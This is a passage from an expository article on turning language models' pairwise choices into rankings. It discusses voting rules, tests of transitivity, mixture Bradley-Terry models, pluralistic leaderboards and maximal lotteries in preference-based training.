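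This supports combining several runs, but not ranked pairs in particular, because Lee and colleagues did not try another voting rule. Their data also show the rule's difficulty with equal margins. The 100 genes make 4,950 pairs, but ten complete ballots allow only five margins above zero (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10), so many pairs have the same margin. The researchers break these ties first by the winner's number of votes, which is always the same for equal margins, and then alphabetically. If the ballots produce cycles, the genes' names can therefore affect their ranking.

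### When the choice of rule matters

The choice of rule matters little when there are no cycles and plenty of data. Hariri and colleagues compared 72 ranking methods in a setting where the pairwise counts could not form cycles. With 80 answers per question, the average Kendall correlation with the ranking by accuracy was 0.93 to 0.95, depending on the competition. With one answer per question, even the best method reached only 0.78 to 0.86, and 21 methods tied for best on the hardest competition. Collecting more answers improved the rankings more than choosing a better method did.

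A few methods deviated from the order of accuracy with all 80 answers, including some versions of minimax and of Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates options with below-average Borda scores. The lowest correlation in each competition was between 0.68 and 0.79. Minimax based on margins would have matched the order of accuracy exactly, because each model's worst margin in these data is its distance from the best model. The minimax versions that deviated must therefore measure defeats differently, such as by the number of opposing votes.

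Cycles mostly involve options of similar quality. GPT-4-Turbo produced twice as many cycles for similar systems as for clearly different ones, and BlitzRank's cycles contained documents with similar keyword scores. Different rules will therefore mostly agree on which options are good and disagree on the order of close rivals. On a leaderboard, an experimenter can report close rivals as tied. The choice of rule matters more when a system must pick a single answer from ten similar ones. Hu and colleagues found that removing cycles helped with this task.

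Sparse data also make cycles more likely. A third of Liu and colleagues' tables, each based on five questions, contained a cycle, while Xu and colleagues found none after averaging over the whole of AlpacaEval. An experimenter who finds a cycle between systems should therefore ask more questions before looking for a better rule. If the cycle persists, the choice of rule can change the ranking no matter how much data the experimenter collects. None of these studies isolated persistent cycles to test which rule's ranking agreed best with people.

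## What the ranking says about a model whose choices cycle

An experimenter who publishes a ranking of a language model's values usually applies a ranking rule to the model's choices and concludes that the model prefers the options in the resulting order. Anyone with the data can check the choices and rerun the rule, but the choices and the rule's output don't by themselves establish that conclusion. In the four-option example, Kemeny's rule returns ABCD, which would mean that the model prefers A to D, but the model chose D over A in 14 of its 21 answers. To discount those 14 answers, the experimenter has to assume that the model has a single underlying order and that answers against it are errors.

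### Why a transitive result is no evidence

The ranking's transitivity is not evidence for that assumption, because the rule guarantees it. If a model flipped a coin to choose between each pair of ten options, its answers would have about a one in ten million chance of being transitive, but Kemeny's rule would still return a ranking. The rule also returns the same ranking, ABCD, for the four-option example and for a model that follows that order in every answer. Evidence of coherence has to come from the choices themselves. Researchers who test preferences in people and animals have the same problem, and *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* proposes publishing an "intransitivity ratio" with any ranking derived from pairs.

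Choices without a cycle are better evidence of transitivity, but a small sample can lack cycles by luck. Most statistical tests assume transitivity and reject it only if the data contradict it, so small samples pass easily. The test in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* assumes the opposite and accepts transitivity only if the data rule out a violation in every triple of options. The four-option example fails this test because its majorities form cycles. Even with no cycles and every majority at exactly 60 per cent, it would need about 105 answers per pair to pass at the usual 5 per cent level.

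A model that passes a test of transitivity may still be ordering the options by something other than the value in question. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers about wrongful acts, four of the five models ranked physical harm as the worst kind of violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But people had rated the examples of physical harm as more severe than the examples of disloyalty at every level of the test, so the models may have ranked the severity of the examples rather than the principles behind them. Wasson and colleagues therefore call transitivity necessary but not sufficient for saying that a model weighs moral values.

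### Testing for one order plus noise

The assumption that choices reflect a single order with errors can be tested. Suppose that each option has a fixed score and that every comparison adds random noise to both scores, with the same distribution for all options. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C. The choice probabilities must then satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

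Chawla and colleagues tested this condition on seven open-weight models. Each model compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The sacrifice task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's answers to such dilemmas.

For each task, the researchers ranked the items by win rate and examined every set of three. In each set, they measured how far the top item's share of wins against the bottom item fell below the larger of two other shares, the top item's against the middle item and the middle item's against the bottom item. They counted a surplus as zero. To estimate the average shortfall from noise alone, they fitted a rising curve that predicted each pair's result from the gap in win rates, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it.

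The real shortfall was significantly larger than noise would produce in nearly every combination of model and task. The excess remained when the researchers analysed each wording and each option order separately, so pooling different prompts doesn't explain it. The average excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

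These results are strong evidence against Bradley-Terry as a description of the models, but they are still consistent with a single ranking. The Thurstone model in *Utility Engineering*, which lets noise differ between options, can violate strong stochastic transitivity. It did so when fitted to the earlier example, where X came first even though it beat Z less often than Y did.

The test's curve approximates noisy scores well mainly when the scores are close together, so a tiny excess such as 0.0002 means little. The test can also miss cycles, because it detects only a top item that does too badly against a bottom one. In the four-option example, where the order by win rate is BADC, both cyclic triples have a shortfall of zero.

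### A mixture of orderings

Chawla and colleagues propose that the models hold several orderings, in line with their "parliament of thoughts". Their mixture Bradley-Terry model gives each ordering *k* a weight *w*ₖ and its own set of scores *θ*ₖ. To produce an answer, it picks an ordering at random according to the weights. With probability *α*ₖ it then flips a coin, and otherwise it follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities for that ordering:

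P(X over Y) = sum over *k* of *w*ₖ × (*α*ₖ/2 + (1 − *α*ₖ) × e^*θ*ₖ(X) / (e^*θ*ₖ(X) + e^*θ*ₖ(Y)))

The coin flips account for models whose output describes their choices as random. The researchers allowed up to five orderings and used a prior that favours fewer. The table gives the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. An asterisk marks a fit that failed the researchers' checks of the fitting procedure.

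| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Some orderings are easy to interpret. People's answers to the Moral Machine split into three orderings, and a single ranking would hide this disagreement. The largest, with 59 per cent of the weight, favours sparing children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Another, with 26 per cent, favours sparing doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering, which resembles the largest human one.

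Other orderings reflect confusion about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its main ordering, but third in two others with a combined weight of 41 per cent. Denver is the 19th-largest US city. Several orderings are therefore not enough to show that a model holds several systems of value.

To check whether the extra orderings were overfitting, the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ordering, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. The gains were small or absent on jokes and populations, even though the mixture had several orderings for most of the models.

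The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. A single Bradley-Terry ordering with coin flips always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so a fit with one ordering cannot account for any excess. OLMo 3 7B has one ordering for half-lives but an excess of 0.077, among the largest in the study. Gemma 4 31B has one ordering on the Moral Machine and an excess of 0.033. These violations must have another cause, such as unequal noise or comparisons that use different features for different pairs.

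Psychologists had already used the idea without assuming Bradley-Terry scores. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* tests whether each of a person's choices could come from one of several strict orderings. Most of the tables that Wasson and colleagues collected from language models failed such a test. Wasson and colleagues elicited answers differently from Chawla and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Together, though, they make it unsafe to assume that a cycle comes from several coherent perspectives.

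### The case for a single ranking

Someone may need a single ranking even when the model's preferences cycle. A hospital that uses a model to help order its patients still has to see one of them first. The ranking is then a decision about how to use the model's answers, and people can judge it by the properties of the voting rule and by the results of using it. This practical need can justify producing a ranking even if the model has no single order, but it gives no reason to report that ranking as the model's values.

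A defender can also point out that most cycles involve options of similar quality. If the model consistently prefers the top ten outcomes to the bottom ten, a ranking shows this correctly, and mistakes in ordering close neighbours do little harm. If the errors in the model's choices are also independent and equally likely for every pair, then by Young's argument Kemeny's ranking is the one most likely to be the true order.

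However, close options can produce cycles without any noise. The psychologist Amos Tversky designed sets of gambles in which the chance of winning rises in small steps as the prize falls, for example from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will take the larger prize when comparing neighbours but the better chance when comparing gambles further apart, and so will produce the same cycle every time.

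In 2026, Song and colleagues gave these gambles and similar ones to 20 language models. Of the 330 cyclic triples they found, 222 ran in the direction Tversky's rule predicts and 108 ran in the other. If the cycles were pure noise, neither direction should be favoured. Five models leaned the other way, but the overall pattern shows that an experimenter can't dismiss a cycle as noise just because the options are close. Asking about each pair more often would help distinguish a systematic cycle from noise, because only noise shrinks with more answers.

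### Different preferences behind the same table

More answers per pair still cannot settle whether a model has one order or several. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), construct two groups of voters whose preferences over six language models are very different but produce identical pairwise results. With the options numbered 1 to 6, the ballots are:

| Group | Ballots |
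|---|---|
| Divided | 60 per cent vote 123456 and 40 per cent vote 654321 |
| Mixed | 10 per cent each vote 123645, 324651, 341625, 152643, 254613, 145632, 145623, 235614, 235641 and 134652 |

In both groups, the option with the lower number wins every pair by 60 to 40. Every rule that uses only pairwise results therefore gives both groups the same ranking, which is 123456 under Borda's, Kemeny's and Schulze's rules and ranked pairs. The top three are a good selection for the mixed group, because they include every voter's favourite, but in the divided group they are the three least favourite options of 40 per cent of the voters.

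A language model could produce this table in a third way, by having the single order 123456 and making an independent error in 40 per cent of its answers. Every share is 60 per cent in all three cases, so strong stochastic transitivity holds and even this strict test cannot distinguish them. The difference matters a lot in practice, because someone who asks the divided model several questions might get the minority perspective every time, while someone who asks the noisy model would get unrelated errors.

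This also limits what the mixture Bradley-Terry model can recover. It uses only the number of wins for each pair, so it has no record of which answers came from the same perspective. Its orderings depend partly on the assumption that each one follows a Bradley-Terry model. In simulations, Chawla and colleagues recovered up to four orderings well, but they generated the data from the mixture model itself. They note that independent evidence, such as the reasoning a model writes before it answers, would strengthen the case.

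Haghtalab and colleagues solve the problem for leaderboards by asking each user about several pairs. They aim for local stability. A ranking is locally stable if, for every *k*, no option outside the top *k* is preferred to all of the top *k* by more than 1/*k* of users. The ranking 123456 fails in the divided group because 40 per cent of users, more than one third, prefer option 6 to all of the top three. Their method guarantees a weaker condition, in which the permitted share is larger by a constant factor. In experiments based on data from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, it came closer to local stability than Bradley-Terry did.

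An experimenter could similarly ask a language model about several pairs in one conversation, or ask for a complete ranking each time. This would show which preferences occur together, but it may change the preferences. When Song and colleagues gave each of 12 models a record of its last ten choices, the average number of tests the models passed, out of 30, fell from 22.7 to 11.1 for weak stochastic transitivity and from 26.4 to 16.7 for the mixture of rankings.

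### Maximal lotteries

Instead of a ranking, an experimenter can report several orderings with their weights, as Chawla and colleagues do, or tiers that leave some pairs undecided. A maximal lottery is another alternative. It assigns each option a probability *p*, chosen so that no rival is preferred on balance to an option drawn from the lottery:

sum of *p*(X) *m*(X, Y) over all options X ≥ 0, for every rival Y

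In the four-option example, the lottery assigns probability 3/11 to A, 7/11 to B, 1/11 to D and 0 to C. The table shows each probability multiplied by the option's margin over each rival.

| Rival | From A | From B | From D | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −7/11 | 7/11 | 0 |
| B | 3/11 | 0 | −3/11 | 0 |
| C | 33/11 | 35/11 | −9/11 | 59/11 |
| D | −21/11 | 21/11 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities come from the cycle A > B > D > A. Each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 3 parts, B gets 7 and D gets 1. C gets nothing because the other three, weighted by these shares, beat it by an average of 5.4.

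Maximal lotteries come from game theory. Two players each name an option without knowing the other's choice, and the payoff is the margin between the two options. A maximal lottery is a strategy that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists, and linear programming finds it quickly. Germain Kreweras proposed a version in 1965, and Peter Fishburn proposed the general method in 1984. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026), the lottery is unique whenever the number of voters is odd.

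Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement but fails independence of clones, while ranked pairs does the reverse. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, proved that maximal lotteries satisfy versions of both. Reinforcement here means that if two groups of voters produce the same lottery, the combined group produces it too. Independence of clones means that if an option appears in several versions, they split its original probability in the same proportions as in a lottery among those versions alone. Under mild technical conditions, no other method has both properties. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) recommends these properties for comparing AI agents, where near-identical entries are common.

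The lottery favours options that hold up well against the others, so its probabilities don't measure how often a model's perspectives favour each option. Picking at random one of the 27 consistent voters who would produce the four-option table, and taking their favourite, would give A a probability of 10/27, C 8/27, D 7/27 and B 2/27. By contrast, the lottery gives B 64 per cent and C zero.

A lottery also cannot replace a full ranking. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery gives it probability 1 and every other option 0, so it leaves the others unranked. This also makes the result sensitive to close margins. If one answer in the four-option example changed from A to B, B would beat every rival and its probability would rise from 7/11 to 1. Since the lottery uses only margins, it picks option 1 with certainty for both the divided and the mixed group.

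Brandl and colleagues suggest using lotteries for frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as where a group of coworkers has lunch. They add that the probabilities can serve as shares of time or money. An experimenter can report the probabilities without drawing an option. This shows that A, B and D are in contention and C is not, without imposing an order that the majorities contradict.

### Lotteries in training

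Developers who train chatbots on human preferences usually fit a Bradley-Terry score, or reward, to each answer and train the model to produce answers with high rewards. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats disagreement between people as noise around a shared truth. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) object in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the answer most people like best can fail to get the highest reward, just as Borda's rule put B ahead of A in the earlier example once C was added.

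Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that doesn't use a reward. It trains a model to give answers that people would choose over those of any rival model at least half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method approximates a maximal lottery, which would always choose A in that example. If three people's preferences form Condorcet's cycle, the lottery gives each option a one-third chance. A language model can follow this lottery easily because it already samples its answers at random.

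*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward can represent the majority preferences between answers only if they contain no cycle. It also shows that Nash learning, without a penalty for departing from the original model, produces a mixture of answers exactly when no answer beats all the others, so a cycle among the top answers preserves some variety. But if 51 per cent of people prefer one answer to every alternative, the trained model always gives that answer, and the other 49 per cent have no influence.
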